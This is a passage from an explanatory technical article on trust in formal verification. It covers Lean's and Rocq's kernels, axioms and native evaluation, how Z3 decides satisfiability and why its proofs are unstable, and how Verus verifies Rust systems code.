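  intro h
  exact And.intro h.right h.left
```

Lean's parser first turns the text into a syntax tree. The elaborator then works out what the statement means, filling in details the user left out. The word `by` starts the tactics. The tactic `intro h` builds the outer part of the term, `fun (h : A ∧ B) => ?`, and leaves a gap of type `B ∧ A`. The tactic `exact` fills the gap. When no gaps remain, Lean sends the finished term to the kernel.

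The kernel checks that the name is new and that the statement is a type with no stray variables. It then infers the type of the proof term, as in the six steps above, and compares the result with the statement. The following table shows which parts of the process a user has to trust.

| Part of the process | Result | Must the user trust it? |
|---|---|---|
| Parser and elaborator, applied to the statement | Formal statement | Yes, unless the user inspects the formal statement separately |
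| Elaborator and tactics, applied to the proof | Proof term | No |
| Kernel | Acceptance or rejection | Yes |
| Compiler | Running program | Only for claims about the running program, or for proofs that use native evaluation |

The table applies only if the proof term reaches the kernel intact. *Type Checking in Lean 4* recommends exporting the proof to a file and checking it there, because relying on a normal Lean session also means trusting the code around the kernel. Users don't have to trust the program that writes the file, because the checker can display the statement it checked.

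Kernels do catch errors made by tactics. In Rute's discussion, Carneiro used the non-transitive equality to make two standard Lean tactics produce an ill-typed term. The tactics reported success, but the kernel rejected the term, with a message that such errors usually come from "a buggy tactic".

Because tactics are untrusted, their code can also break the rules of the logic. Aesop, a Lean library that searches for proofs automatically, uses a data type that violates the positivity condition. Its developers marked the type `unsafe`, which lets programs use it but bars it from proofs. The kernel still checks the proofs Aesop finds, so users can rely on them without examining Aesop.

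### Axioms

If the kernel implements its rules correctly, its acceptance of a theorem means that the statement follows, in Lean's or Rocq's logic, from the axioms that the proof uses. It says nothing about whether the axioms are reasonable. Lean has three standard ones:

- `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` makes two values equal in a quotient if they are equivalent.
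- `Classical.choice` produces a value of a type from a proof that the type has one.

Together, these axioms imply the law of excluded middle, that every proposition is either true or false, and allow the ordinary reasoning of university mathematics. But an axiom has no reduction rule, so a calculation that reaches one may stop there. The tactic `decide` proves a proposition such as 2 + 2 ≠ 5 by running a procedure that determines whether it is true. In an example from Lean's manual, `decide` fails on an unspecified proposition because the only available procedure comes from `Classical.choice` and cannot run.

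Lean's `#print axioms` command, followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or indirectly. If the list includes `sorryAx`, part of a proof is unfinished. An unfamiliar name is an extra assumption, which the user has to judge acceptable before relying on the theorem. Users need this check because Lean's editor can mark a theorem as proved even when a result it relies on is incomplete.

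Rocq's corresponding command is `Print Assumptions`. Rocq's basic logic includes none of Lean's three axioms, so users who want classical reasoning import the axioms they need, and the command then lists them. Since version 9.2, released in March 2026, the command also examines the statements of the axioms, because a definition used in such a statement may depend on another axiom. Earlier versions could miss that other axiom.

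### Native evaluation

Running a long calculation inside a kernel is slow, so Lean can instead compile the calculation to machine code, run it and accept the answer through an axiom. A user requests this with `decide +native`. Some tactics also use it internally, including `bv_decide`, which proves statements about fixed-width binary numbers.

The trusted base then grows a great deal, to include Lean's compiler and every place where a library substitutes faster code for a definition. If a substitute gives a different answer from the definition on even one input, someone may be able to prove a false statement. The bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem from Trail of Bits exploited such a mismatch in a low-level function that extracts part of a string. The company found it while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review.

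Lean's manual describes native evaluation as generally trustworthy inside an honest tactic such as `bv_decide`, where the compiled code is fixed and has been vetted. According to the manual, the axiom `Lean.trustCompiler` shows that a proof used native evaluation, but in the version Trail of Bits tested, each native calculation appeared as a separate axiom. Independent checkers cannot confirm these proofs because they have no access to Lean's compiler. To get the full benefit of a small kernel, a project therefore has to avoid native evaluation, even if its proofs take much longer to check.

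Rocq has long relied more on computation in the kernel. Its best-known early success, the proof of the four colour theorem, depended on a very large kernel computation. Rocq's `native_compute` command compiles calculations to machine code, and version 9.2 restored it on some computers where recent releases had disabled it.

### Consistency of the two logics

Even a bug-free kernel would be useless if its logic could prove False. A consistent logic of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The best available result is that the logic is consistent if some other, better-understood theory is.

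Carneiro proved such a result for Lean 3 in his 2019 thesis, *The Type Theory of Lean*. The comparison theory is ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, plus n inaccessible cardinals for every whole number n. An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size so large that the standard operations on smaller sets never reach it. These cardinals provide sets large enough to serve as universes, and any single proof needs only finitely many of them because it mentions only finitely many universes. Carneiro's proof interprets each type as a set and each term as an element of that set. A true proposition becomes a set with one element, which fits proof irrelevance, and a false one becomes the empty set. Each rule of the logic preserves the interpretation, so a proof of False would have to be an element of the empty set.

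In an earlier version of *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2024) reported a mistake in the thesis's proof that a term has only one type, up to definitional equality. The proof sorted typing facts into numbered stages and assumed that substituting a stage-j term into a stage-i term would give a result whose stage is at most the larger of i and j, but the result may reach stage i + j. Carneiro therefore downgraded the claim to a conjecture. The consistency proof still holds because it can be completed without this claim, but proving a checker correct requires the claim or something like it.

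Second, Lean 4 changed the logic. Its kernel gained nested inductive types and a new equality rule for records. Carneiro writes that the thesis's proof no longer applies directly, although a dissertation by Sebastian Ullrich covers some of the changes. Carneiro's formal account of the logic did not yet specify exactly which inductive types are allowed, which he called the largest theoretical gap. Work has moved quickly since then, and two verified checkers have checked the Riemann proof.

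For Rocq, the main effort is MetaRocq, which describes Rocq's logic inside Rocq and includes a verified kernel for much of it. Its published proofs assume that reduction always ends, which implies consistency, and they take the guard condition as given. Those are substantial assumptions, since all three of the inconsistencies fixed in Rocq 9.1 came from the guard checker. In the 2022 discussion, Carneiro called the soundness of Coq an open question, meaning that there was no proof for the whole system. No one in the discussion suggested that its core logic was inconsistent.

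### Paulson's objection

In July 2026, Paulson objected that these kernels do too much in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog Machine Logic. He was responding after a bug had let a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers, pass Lean's kernel. He noted that Isabelle had had soundness bugs too.

Paulson's alternative is the approach of Isabelle/HOL and HOL Light, whose kernels contain a few rules of logic and no rules for inductive types or recursive functions. Library code constructs those from simpler objects and proves, through the kernel, that they behave correctly. HOL Light's kernel is about 500 lines long. If the code that constructs an inductive type has a bug, the proof fails and no false theorem results, whereas the same bug in Lean's kernel could let Lean accept a false theorem. Paulson observes that only the systems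 that store proof objects seem to need everything in the kernel. This is a problem for supporters of the de Bruijn criterion, which was meant to keep the checker small.

Lean's history supports him. Carneiro reports that nobody found a soundness bug in the kernel of any Lean 3 release. The comparison with Lean 4 is not entirely fair, because Lean 3 had fewer users and nobody was using AI to search it for bugs. But Lean 3 translated nested types into simpler ones before they reached the kernel. Lean 4 handles them inside the kernel, and the July bug was in that code, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026).

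Leonardo de Moura's postmortem is the closest thing to an official reply to Paulson, though it does not mention him. As quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, it says that the developers pushed a fix one hour after receiving a small proof of False. De Moura stresses that the bug was in the implementation, not in Lean's underlying theory. That is reassuring for existing theorems, which can be rechecked with the repaired kernel, but it doesn't answer Paulson's complaint about how much code has to be correct.

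A better defence of large kernels is that they can compute. In Lean and Rocq, a function is a procedure that the kernel can run, so it can check that 2 + 2 = 4 by calculation alone. HOL Light has to justify each step of the same calculation with a rule of logic, which becomes slow when a proof involves millions of steps. The blog Mathematics and Computation (2016) goes further and argues that computation needs no justification from logic, because even traditional logic depends on manipulating symbols, such as substituting a term for a variable.

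This defence works well for beta reduction and arithmetic, which are simple operations that large proofs use constantly. It is much weaker for nested inductive types, which Lean 3 handled without kernel support. Keeping them outside the kernel requires extra work from developers and can make some definitions slower to use, but AI systems that write millions of lines of proof in days have greatly reduced the effort this work takes since Lean 4's designers moved these types into the kernel.

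## How Z3 decides whether a formula can be true

Lean's and Rocq's kernels check proofs that other programs have found. Z3 searches for an answer itself, and a verifier such as Verus accepts that answer without checking a proof. People who prefer this arrangement give up the small kernel for automation, since Z3 usually answers within seconds.

### Proving a claim by refuting its negation

Z3 looks for values that make a formula true, so a verifier gives it the negation of the claim to be proved. If nothing can make the negation true, the claim has no counterexample. Z3 returns one of three answers:

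- `sat`, for satisfiable, means that some values make the formula true. For a verifier, those values describe a case that breaks the specification.
- `unsat` means that no values make it true, so the verifier reports that the program meets its specification.
- `unknown` means that Z3 gave up. The program may still be correct, but the verifier has to report a failure, as it does when Z3 runs out of time.

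For the midpoint function with the correct formula, the query contains three statements about whole numbers:

```
lo ≤ hi
r = lo + (hi − lo)/2
not (lo ≤ r and r ≤ hi)
```

The last line is the negated claim. It is true if r is below lo or above hi, so a proof has to rule out both cases.

### Boolean search and clause learning

Z3 first replaces each condition with a letter, ignoring what the condition means: P for lo ≤ hi, E for the second line (including the rounding), A for lo ≤ r and B for r ≤ hi. The query's Boolean skeleton is then P, E, and "not A or not B". Each of these three parts is a clause, which is one or more letters or negated letters joined by "or". Z3 can rewrite any skeleton as clauses by adding extra letters.

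A component called a SAT solver looks for a way to make every clause true. In this case it can set P and E to true and A to false. Components called theory solvers then check whether any numbers fit that choice. If none do, they return a new clause that excludes the combination, and the SAT solver tries again. The search ends with `sat` if every theory solver accepts an assignment, or with `unsat` if the clauses contradict each other.

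Larger skeletons need a more careful search, and the standard method is conflict-driven clause learning. The SAT solver guesses the value of a letter, works out what the clauses then force, and guesses again. Suppose a formula includes these clauses:

```
not q or s
not q or t
not s or not t
```

The solver has already guessed that an unrelated variable, p, is true, and now guesses that q is true. The first clause forces s to be true and the second forces t to be true, which violates the third. The solver traces the conflict back through the forced values to q alone, so it adds the clause "not q". It also undoes its guess about p, since the new clause doesn't depend on p. Without the new clause, the solver could later set p to false and run into the same conflict again.

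### Theory solvers

The arithmetic solver handles the midpoint query. Let m be (hi − lo)/2 rounded down, so r = lo + m. Rounding down means 2m ≤ hi − lo ≤ 2m + 1.

Suppose first that r < lo, which makes m negative. The solver starts with the simplex method, which handles linear inequalities quickly but allows fractions. It finds a solution with lo = hi and m = −1/2. Since m must be a whole number, the solver then considers m ≥ 0 and m ≤ −1 separately, a technique called branch and bound. The case m ≥ 0 contradicts m being negative. The case m ≤ −1 gives hi − lo ≤ 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1, which contradicts lo ≤ hi.

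Now suppose r > hi. Then m > hi − lo, and since hi − lo is at least 0, m is positive. But hi − lo is also at least 2m, so m > 2m, which is impossible for a positive number.

The first contradiction gives the SAT solver the clause "not P or not E or A", and the second gives it "not P or not E or B". Because P and E are true, A and B must both be true, but the original query contains "not A or not B". No assignment satisfies all of these clauses, so Z3 returns `unsat`.

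Other theory solvers deal with other kinds of data. The equality solver uses the rule that a function gives equal outputs for equal inputs. If a = b and g(f(a)) = u, it concludes that f(a) = f(b), then g(f(a)) = g(f(b)), and therefore g(f(b)) = u. If the SAT solver has also assumed that g(f(b)) ≠ u, the equality solver reports a conflict and lists the three assumptions that caused it.

Arrays need two more rules. After a program writes v at position i, reading position i gives v, and reading any other position gives the old value. If the program then reads position j, the solver may have to consider the cases i = j and i ≠ j separately.

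Z3 can turn each bit of a fixed-width number, or bit vector, into a Boolean variable and describe addition as a circuit. Each bit of the sum depends on two input bits and the carry from the previous place. Dropping the final carry makes the arithmetic wrap. With this encoding, the query for the faulty formula (lo + hi)/2 is satisfiable, and Z3 could return lo = 200 and hi = 250 as an answer.

### Combining the theories

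Many proofs need several of these solvers. *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which presents a much smaller solver with the same basic design, gives an example from Verus. A function goes through a list `a` and keeps a number `ub` that is at least as large as every entry so far. When it reaches a larger entry, it raises `ub` to match.

Verus must show that each pass through the loop preserves this property. The negated claim is that, after the pass for position i, some position j₀ ≤ i holds an entry larger than the new ub. If j₀ < i, this is impossible, because the entry was already within the old bound and the new bound is no smaller. Otherwise i ≤ j₀ < i + 1, from which the arithmetic solver derives j₀ = i. It passes this equality to the equality solver, which derives that a[j₀] and a[i] are the same entry. This case is also impossible, because the new ub is at least a[i]. The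 arithmetic solver could not have found this contradiction alone, because it treats a[j₀] and a[i] as unrelated numbers.

Sundance provisionally treats terms as equal if they have the same value in the arithmetic solver's current solution. It adds a clause about two terms only if treating them as equal causes a conflict. Passing on every possible equality would add too many clauses to the search.

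### The cost of satisfiability

A formula with n Boolean variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments. Clause learning often lets Z3 skip all but a tiny fraction of them, because formulas from real programs have a lot of structure. But nobody knows a fast method that works for every formula, and whether one exists is the open P versus NP problem.

Many researchers had also assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that satisfiability takes exponential time in the worst case even when each clause has at most three literals. AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow discusses in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

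The refutation has not changed practical solving. Anthropic makes no claim in its paper about solving formulas in practice, according to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026). GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that the new approach becomes faster than naive search only at about 10 million variables. Trying every assignment at that size would take 2 to the power of 10 million steps, so neither method could finish. Ryan Williams of MIT, who had doubted the hypothesis for years, called the refutation "still a theoretical result" in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), although he thinks it opens the way to much more efficient computing.

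### Quantifiers and triggers

Program verification needs more than a fast method for satisfiability, because most queries contain quantifiers, statements that begin "for every". No algorithm can decide every formula that combines quantifiers with arithmetic and functions. In the list example, the property of ub covers every earlier position j. Z3 cannot try them all, so it must choose which values of j to use.

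A verifier guides the choice by attaching a trigger to the statement. A trigger is a pattern, in this case a[j]. Z3 uses E-matching to search the query for terms that fit the pattern, taking into account the equalities already established. The term a[j₀] fits, so Z3 adds the statement for j = j₀, which the proof needs.

If no term fits the trigger, Z3 never uses the statement, even if the proof depends on it. Z3 also can't conclude that the formula is satisfiable, since a value it never tried might have produced a contradiction, so it returns `unknown`. Verifiers usually turn off Z3's other ways of choosing values, so a poorly chosen trigger can make a correct program fail to verify.

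A trigger that fits too often causes different problems. Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2026), in *A Deeper Look at Depth*, use this example, with f(x) as the trigger:

```
for every x, f(x + 1) > f(x)
f(0) > 0
f(3) < 0
```

The term f(0) matches the trigger and gives f(1) > f(0). This creates the term f(1), which also matches and gives f(2) > f(1). One more step gives f(3) > f(2), so f(3) is positive, which contradicts the last line. Without that line there would be no contradiction, and Z3 could keep creating new terms forever, which is called a matching loop.

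To stop such loops, verifiers set a limit on the depth of terms. Terms in the original query have depth 0, and a term that Z3 creates is normally one level deeper than the term that matched the trigger. With a limit of 1 in the example, Z3 would return `unknown` even though the three statements contradict each other. With a higher limit, Z3 can find more proofs, but it may also spend longer on useless terms and run out of time.

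### Why a harmless edit can break a proof

A verifier can give a statement a larger weight, so that each use adds more to the depth. Cebeci and colleagues add a second statement to their example, with a weight of 3, that produces f(2) directly from f(0). The original statement has a weight of 1 and takes two steps. The depth of f(2) is therefore 3 or 2, depending on the order in which Z3 explores the possibilities. With a limit of 3, Z3 can continue from depth 2 and return `unsat`, but at depth 3 it has to stop and return `unknown`.

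Renaming a variable or moving a lemma can change that order without changing what the program means. As a result, a proof that used to work can fail after an edit elsewhere in the code, a problem users call proof instability. De Moura lists it among Z3's main problems in software verification, along with opaque proofs and poor scaling.

In *Mariposa*, Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2023) measured how common instability is. They took 17,043 queries from six finished projects, most of them written in Dafny or F⋆, two verification languages that rely on Z3. For each query they made 60 variants by shuffling the order of the assumptions, 60 by renaming symbols and 60 by changing Z3's random seed. Every variant had the same meaning as the original, and Z3 had 60 seconds to solve each one. They classed a query as unstable if statistical tests put its success rate between 5% and 95%, or if the three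 kinds of change gave different verdicts.

With the newest version of Z3 at the time, 2.6% of the queries were unstable. The Dafny version of Komodo, a security monitor, had the highest rate at 5.0%, or 103 of its 2,054 queries. Even small percentages matter because a project is verified only when every query succeeds. These figures probably understate the instability programmers encounter, because developers have usually repaired the most troublesome proofs by the time a project is finished.

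When Zhou and colleagues raised Z3's time limit to 150 seconds for two of the projects, the share of unstable queries stayed about the same. Some verifiers let users test for instability by changing the random seed, but this missed many cases. In the Dafny version of Komodo, changing the seed alone exposed 3.9% of the unstable queries, while shuffling alone exposed 36.9%.

Upgrading Z3 often made queries less stable. Between a version from June 2019 and one from May 2020, 285 stable queries became unstable. The researchers traced 192 of them to two small changes in how Z3 orders the parts of an "or" statement, the larger of which added 18 lines and deleted 3. Z3's developers had independently found the same two changes and fixed the problem. F⋆ was still using the 2019 version in 2023. Staying on an old version protects existing proofs but misses later fixes, including any for soundness bugs.

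In *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026) measured the spread of solving times relative to the average for queries from three software domains. This measure also captures slowdowns that don't end in failure. Instability was significant in all three domains and was greater for queries that took longer on average.

### Attempts to reduce instability

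Programmers can avoid much of this instability by writing simpler queries. A second version of Komodo used a framework that restricts developers to logic an algorithm can always decide, and 0.52% of its queries were unstable, compared with 4.27% in the comparable part of the Dafny version, though the two versions also differ in other ways. Almost none of the queries from vWasm, a verified compiler written in F⋆, were unstable. Its developers had turned off Z3's solver for nonlinear arithmetic, kept quantifiers to a minimum and picked triggers by hand, which is more work than most projects can take on.

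Verifiers can do some of this work automatically. In *Trigger Selection Strategies to Stabilize Program Verifiers*, Leino and Pit-Claudel moved the choice of triggers from the solver into the verifier, which can detect and prevent many matching loops. Another approach is to remove irrelevant assumptions. Before any are removed, the query for the short list function above is about 6,000 lines long, because Verus includes general facts about lists and other standard types. In *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification*, Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues attribute 78% of the instability in existing collections of queries to irrelevant assumptions. Their tool, Shake, filters out assumptions that seem unrelated to the goal. It reduced instability in Z3 by 29%, well short of 78%, which suggests that it is hard to tell in advance which assumptions a proof will need.

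*Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization* (2024) proposes rewriting queries into a standard form before solving them. If two equivalent queries become identical, Z3 should treat them the same way. For proofs that still break, *Cazamariposas*, by Zhou, Shah and colleagues, presents a tool that diagnoses and repairs individual failures.

These remedies don't change the solver itself. *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability* (Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues, 2025) suggests that much of the instability comes from engineering problems in solvers rather than a fundamental limit. The same group's 2026 work on depth supports this. Since version 5.0, Z3 has tracked the smallest depth at which it has reached a term or an equivalent one, so search order matters much less.

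They tested the change on 55 difficult queries from the Mariposa collection, each in 100 versions. Of these 5,500 versions, the number that returned `unknown` fell from 489 to 29. Timeouts, the more common failure, fell only from 1,813 to 1,779.

### What an unsat answer rests on

When Z3 returns `sat` with a full set of values, anyone can substitute them into the formula and check the result. An `unsat` answer is harder to check because it covers every possible value. Unless Z3 also produces a proof, the user has to trust that its search ruled out only impossible cases.

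Much of the search doesn't affect correctness. A bad guess by the SAT solver only wastes time, and so does a badly chosen value for a quantifier, since a statement that holds for every x holds for that value too. But the code that simplifies the query, produces new clauses, shares equalities between theories and undoes earlier guesses has to be correct. For instance, if Z3 failed to drop the final carry when it translated 8-bit addition, it could return `unsat` for the faulty midpoint formula. Lean's kernel would check the result of any such search, whereas in Z3 the search and the reasoning that has to be correct are parts of the same program.

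Z3 has 519,367 lines of code, excluding blank lines, comments and tests, according to Shah and colleagues. HOL Light's kernel is about a thousandth of that size. A single query uses only some of Z3's code, because Z3 has many uses besides verification. Sundance, a specialised solver, has 13,612 lines of Rust and uses an existing SAT solver. Within 60 seconds, it solved 90.2% of a set of Verus queries that its developers had not used while building it. Z3 solved 99.8% of them, but the comparison favours Z3 because every query came from a project already verified with Z3. Sundance does not support bit vectors or nonlinear arithmetic, so it could not handle the 8-bit version of the midpoint query.

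Z3 can write out a proof when it returns `unsat`. The format is specific to Z3 and does not cover all of its theories and features. The steps are also coarse, so a separate checker may have to redo a good deal of reasoning to confirm one of them. Producing proofs can also slow Z3 down, as Shah and colleagues found when they gave it 60 seconds per query:

| Source of the queries | Solved without proofs | Solved with proofs |
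|---|---|---|
| Verus | 99.8% | 97.7% |
| Dafny | 98.0% | 66.5% |
| F⋆ | 97.8% | 97.7% |

With a 60-second limit, turning on proofs appears to make little difference to how many Verus queries Z3 solves. But programmers usually want an answer much sooner, and with proofs on, Z3 solved only 62.1% of the queries within one second. Shah and colleagues report that program verifiers do not check solver proofs at all. Sundance produces a checkable certificate with every `unsat` answer, but someone who verifies a program with Verus and Z3 today trusts Z3's reasoning directly.

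## How Verus verifies Rust programs and why its users rely on it

Verus users accept Z3's answers without a proof because otherwise the program would often go unverified. Engineers write operating systems, storage systems and memory allocators for speed, using low-level code that is awkward to describe in a proof assistant. The first version of seL4, an operating system kernel verified in Isabelle, needed more than 20 lines of proof for each line of code. In their 2024 paper, Lattuada and colleagues argue that much of the past success in verifying such systems took "heroic developer effort". They want ordinary Rust programmers to be able to verify these systems by writing specifications and proofs in Rust next to the code and leaving most of the proof steps to a solver. The trusted base is much larger than a proof assistant's kernel, but the proof applies to the source file that the programmer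 maintains, so there is no need to keep a second version in another language in sync with it.

### From contracts to verification conditions

In Verus, the midpoint function from the first section looks like this:

```
fn midpoint(lo: u8, hi: u8) -> (r: u8)
    requires lo <= hi,
    ensures lo <= r <= hi,
{
    lo + (hi - lo) / 2
}
```

Verus starts from the postcondition and works backwards through the body to find what must be true at the start, as in Hoare's rule for assignment. It represents `lo` and `hi` as ordinary whole numbers between 0 and 255. Ordinary numbers don't wrap, so this is sound only if no calculation in the program overflows, and Verus therefore adds an obligation for each calculation that might. Z3 has to prove three things here, given that lo ≤ hi:

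1. hi − lo is not below 0.
2. lo + (hi − lo)/2 is not above 255.
3. The result lies between lo and hi.

All three obligations hold. If the programmer writes (lo + hi)/2 instead, the second becomes lo + hi ≤ 255. The inputs 200 and 250 satisfy the precondition but add up to 450, so Verus rejects the function. The postcondition alone would have passed, because it is true in ordinary arithmetic.

The programmer could also keep the faulty formula and add `lo + hi <= 255` to the precondition. Sums in a specification never wrap, so this condition limits the true sum. The function then verifies, but every call must be proved to meet the condition. Verus checks one function at a time. At each call, it proves the precondition and then uses only the postcondition, not the called function's body.

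The programmer writes an invariant for each loop. Verus checks that the invariant holds when the loop starts and that an arbitrary iteration preserves it. When verifying the code after the loop, Verus assumes only that the invariant is true and the loop condition is false.

In the first Verus paper, Lattuada and colleagues demonstrate this with a function that calculates the nth Fibonacci number. Its precondition is that the answer fits into 64 bits. The loop invariant is that two variables hold Fibonacci numbers i and i − 1, and each pass adds them to get number i + 1. To show that this sum doesn't overflow, Verus must prove that number i + 1 is no larger than number n. That follows if Fibonacci numbers never decrease, but proving that they never decrease takes induction, which Z3 does not do by itself. The programmer writes the induction as a recursive function and calls it inside the loop.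 The example has 22 lines of executable code, 20 of specification and 16 of proof, and Verus checks it in about two seconds.

### Specification, proof and executable code

Every function in Verus has one of three modes, with different rules:

| | Specification | Proof | Executable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the compiled program | No | No | Yes |
| Can change variables | No | Yes | Yes |
| Must follow Rust's ownership rules | No | Yes | Yes |
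| Must terminate for the logic to be sound | Yes | Yes | No |

As in Lean and Rocq, a definition that never terminates could be used to prove False, so programmers give each recursive specification or proof function an expression that gets smaller with every call.

All specification and proof code is ghost code, so it adds no overhead when the program runs. It can use numbers of unlimited size, which executable Rust code cannot.

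When Z3 cannot finish a proof by itself, the programmer can add an intermediate claim or send a claim to a more specialised method. For example, `x & 511` keeps the last nine bits of x, which is the same as the remainder when x is divided by 512. Verus normally treats x as a whole number, for which this is hard to prove. The programmer can write:

`assert(x & 511 == x % 512) by (bit_vector);`

Verus then sends Z3 a separate query in which x is a string of bits, and uses the result as a fact about whole numbers in the rest of the proof. Other modes handle multiplication of variables, equations involving remainders, and claims that Verus can prove by calculation.

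Another mode restricts part of a proof to a simple logic that Z3 can always decide. Lattuada and colleagues first needed several days and about 300 lines to verify a distributed database operation that assigns a range of keys to a machine. After they restated the problem in the simpler logic, the developer only had to supply an invariant, which Z3 checked automatically. But for a small locking protocol, the mode replaced a proof of about 25 lines with about 100 lines of boilerplate.

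### Ownership instead of reasoning about memory

Two names in a program can refer to the same memory. Suppose a function moves money from one account to another, and its postcondition says that the first balance falls and the second rises. If a caller passes the same account twice, the balance ends up where it started and the postcondition is false. Dafny's verifier reports that the postcondition might not hold, and the programmer has to realise that the two accounts need to be different. In a larger program, the solver has to determine after each write which other data might have changed.

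Rust's compiler already prevents most of these problems. Each value has one owner, which can lend it to any number of readers or to a single writer, but not to both at once. The compiler's borrow checker enforces this rule. The transfer function borrows both accounts for writing, so the borrow checker rejects a call that passes the same account twice, and Verus never runs Z3 on that call.

Verus can therefore represent a reference as a plain value, without modeling memory in Z3. When a program changes a variable, Verus introduces a new constant for the new value. All other variables keep their existing constants, so no one has to prove that their values are unchanged.

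To measure the benefit, Lattuada and colleagues wrote a program that repeatedly adds items to four linked lists, then checks simple facts about their contents. Each addition increased Verus's verification time by about 1.6 milliseconds. Dafny's time grew sharply, and Low⋆, a part of F⋆ for low-level programs, did not finish with more than one addition. In a separate test, verifying a doubly linked list took 1.15 seconds in Verus, 28 in Dafny and 70 in Low⋆.

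The Verus developers made these measurements themselves, but they took the examples from the other tools and asked those tools' designers to confirm that any changes were reasonable. Ownership does not explain the whole difference, since Creusot, which also verifies Rust, took 31 seconds on the doubly linked list. The developers attribute much of Verus's advantage to its smaller queries.

### Permissions for pointers and threads

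Some programs can't follow Rust's ownership rules. In a doubly linked list, both neighbours of an item hold a pointer to it, so it has no single owner. Rust programmers write such code with features marked `unsafe`, which the compiler does not fully check. Verus instead provides a pointer type called `PPtr` and a separate ghost object called `PointsTo`, which is a permission to use one piece of memory and a record of what is stored there.

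Hance, Elbeheiry and colleagues (2026), in *VerusBelt*, illustrate the method with a short program:

1. The program stores 5 in a new piece of memory and receives a pointer and its permission, which records the value 5.
2. It copies the pointer twice. It can't copy the permission, because Rust's ownership rules apply to it.
3. It writes 7 through the first copy. This requires the permission, which now records 7.
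4. It writes 9 through the second copy, using the same permission, which now records 9.
5. It reads through a third copy, and Verus proves that the result is 9.

When a program frees memory, it gives up its `PointsTo` permission for that memory, so the compiler rejects any later attempt to read it. `PointsTo` is a linear ghost type, where "linear" means its values cannot be copied and "ghost" means Verus erases them before compilation. Z3 only has to prove that the permission belongs to the pointer the program is using. Without a verifier, Rust would have to check this at run time.

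The same idea works for threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time. Two threads cannot write to the same memory at once, because only one can hold the permission to write. A programmer can put the permission inside a lock, and a thread then gets the permission by acquiring the lock.

For more complicated sharing, the programmer describes a protocol in a notation called VerusSync. Suppose two objects must always store the same value. The protocol allows one operation, which changes both, and a thread can perform it only if it holds the ghost objects for both. The programmer states the invariant that the two values are equal, and Verus checks that the operation preserves it. The programmer can then use the invariant when verifying each thread, without reasoning about the order in which the threads run.

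### Systems verified with Verus

The 2024 evaluation covered five systems. The first two are new versions of programs that researchers had already verified with Dafny or a variant of it:

| System | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Proof lines per code line | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronKV, a distributed database | 1,533 | 4,509 | 2.9 | 18 s |
| NR, which lets many processor cores share a data structure | 736 | 5,237 | 7.1 | 9 s |
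| Page table for an operating system | 400 | 5,329 | 13.3 | 34 s |
| Memory allocator | 3,178 | 13,703 | 4.3 | 55 s |
| Log for persistent memory | 739 | 2,913 | 3.9 | 6 s |

The overall ratio of proof to code is about five to one, roughly the same as for Ironclad, a 2014 project that also used a solver. The ports of IronKV and NR to Verus are a fairer test because they compare the same task. The ratio fell from 4.2 to 2.9 for IronKV and from 10.7 to 7.1 for NR. Verification time fell further, from 201 seconds to 18 for IronKV and from 228 to 9 for NR. Programmers rerun the verifier after every change, so they notice the time saved more than the number of lines.

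NR and the log run about as fast as their unverified counterparts, but the memory allocator is slower. It is a partial version of Microsoft's mimalloc that can run only 8 of mimalloc's 19 benchmarks, and it takes 9.7 seconds on one realistic benchmark, compared with 4.6 seconds for the original.

The Verus team's list of publications includes several larger systems built by other groups. Anvil verifies that the programs managing a cluster of computers eventually do their job, which is harder than proving that they never do anything wrong. VeriSMo is a security module for virtual machines whose contents must stay secret from the owner of the host computer, and it has about two lines of proof per line of code. The 2023 version of Atmosphere, an operating system kernel, had 7.5 lines of proof per line of code, and a fuller paper on it appeared at a leading systems conference in 2025. CortenMM,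 a memory manager for operating systems, won a best paper award at the same conference. Anvil and VeriSMo both won best paper awards at another conference in 2024.

Verus is also used in industry. The developers of the log in the table designed it for a large cloud storage system and integrated it into a production codebase with help from engineers at Microsoft's Azure Storage. Because Verus erases the ghost code, the standard Rust compiler compiles the log like any other package. According to Microsoft's *Practical, High-Performance Verification in Rust*, the company is using Verus to develop high-performance systems and is exploring whether language models can make the proofs easier to write. HAMR, a toolchain for building embedded systems, translates its contracts into Verus specifications.

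### Verifying an existing program

Most of these projects were meant to be verified from the start, but in *Applying Modern Verification Techniques to a Root-of-Trust Bootloader*, Gordon and Weinhold (2025) applied Verus to an existing bootloader, with no previous experience of verification. A bootloader starts a device in stages, and each stage of theirs must erase its secrets before it hands control to the next. They proved a property of this kind with 0.56 lines of proof per line of the original program. That is far below the ratios above, but the property is narrow, and they expect the ratio to rise as they specify more of the program.

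They found writing proofs intuitive but reported several deficiencies in Verus:

- They had to write a lot of boilerplate to mark library code as trusted before they could start on the proofs.
- The documentation for ghost variables was poor, so they learned mostly from Verus's own source code.
- Verus did not support some ordinary Rust features, such as constants attached to a type, and working around this made the code longer and harder to read.
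- Verus could reason about pointers to a structure of known size but not about arbitrary stretches of memory. They therefore could not verify a memory allocator, and had no proof that two pointers never overlap.

The last of these affects the tool's guarantee as well as its convenience. The Verus developers were already working on it when the paper appeared.

### What a Verus result relies on

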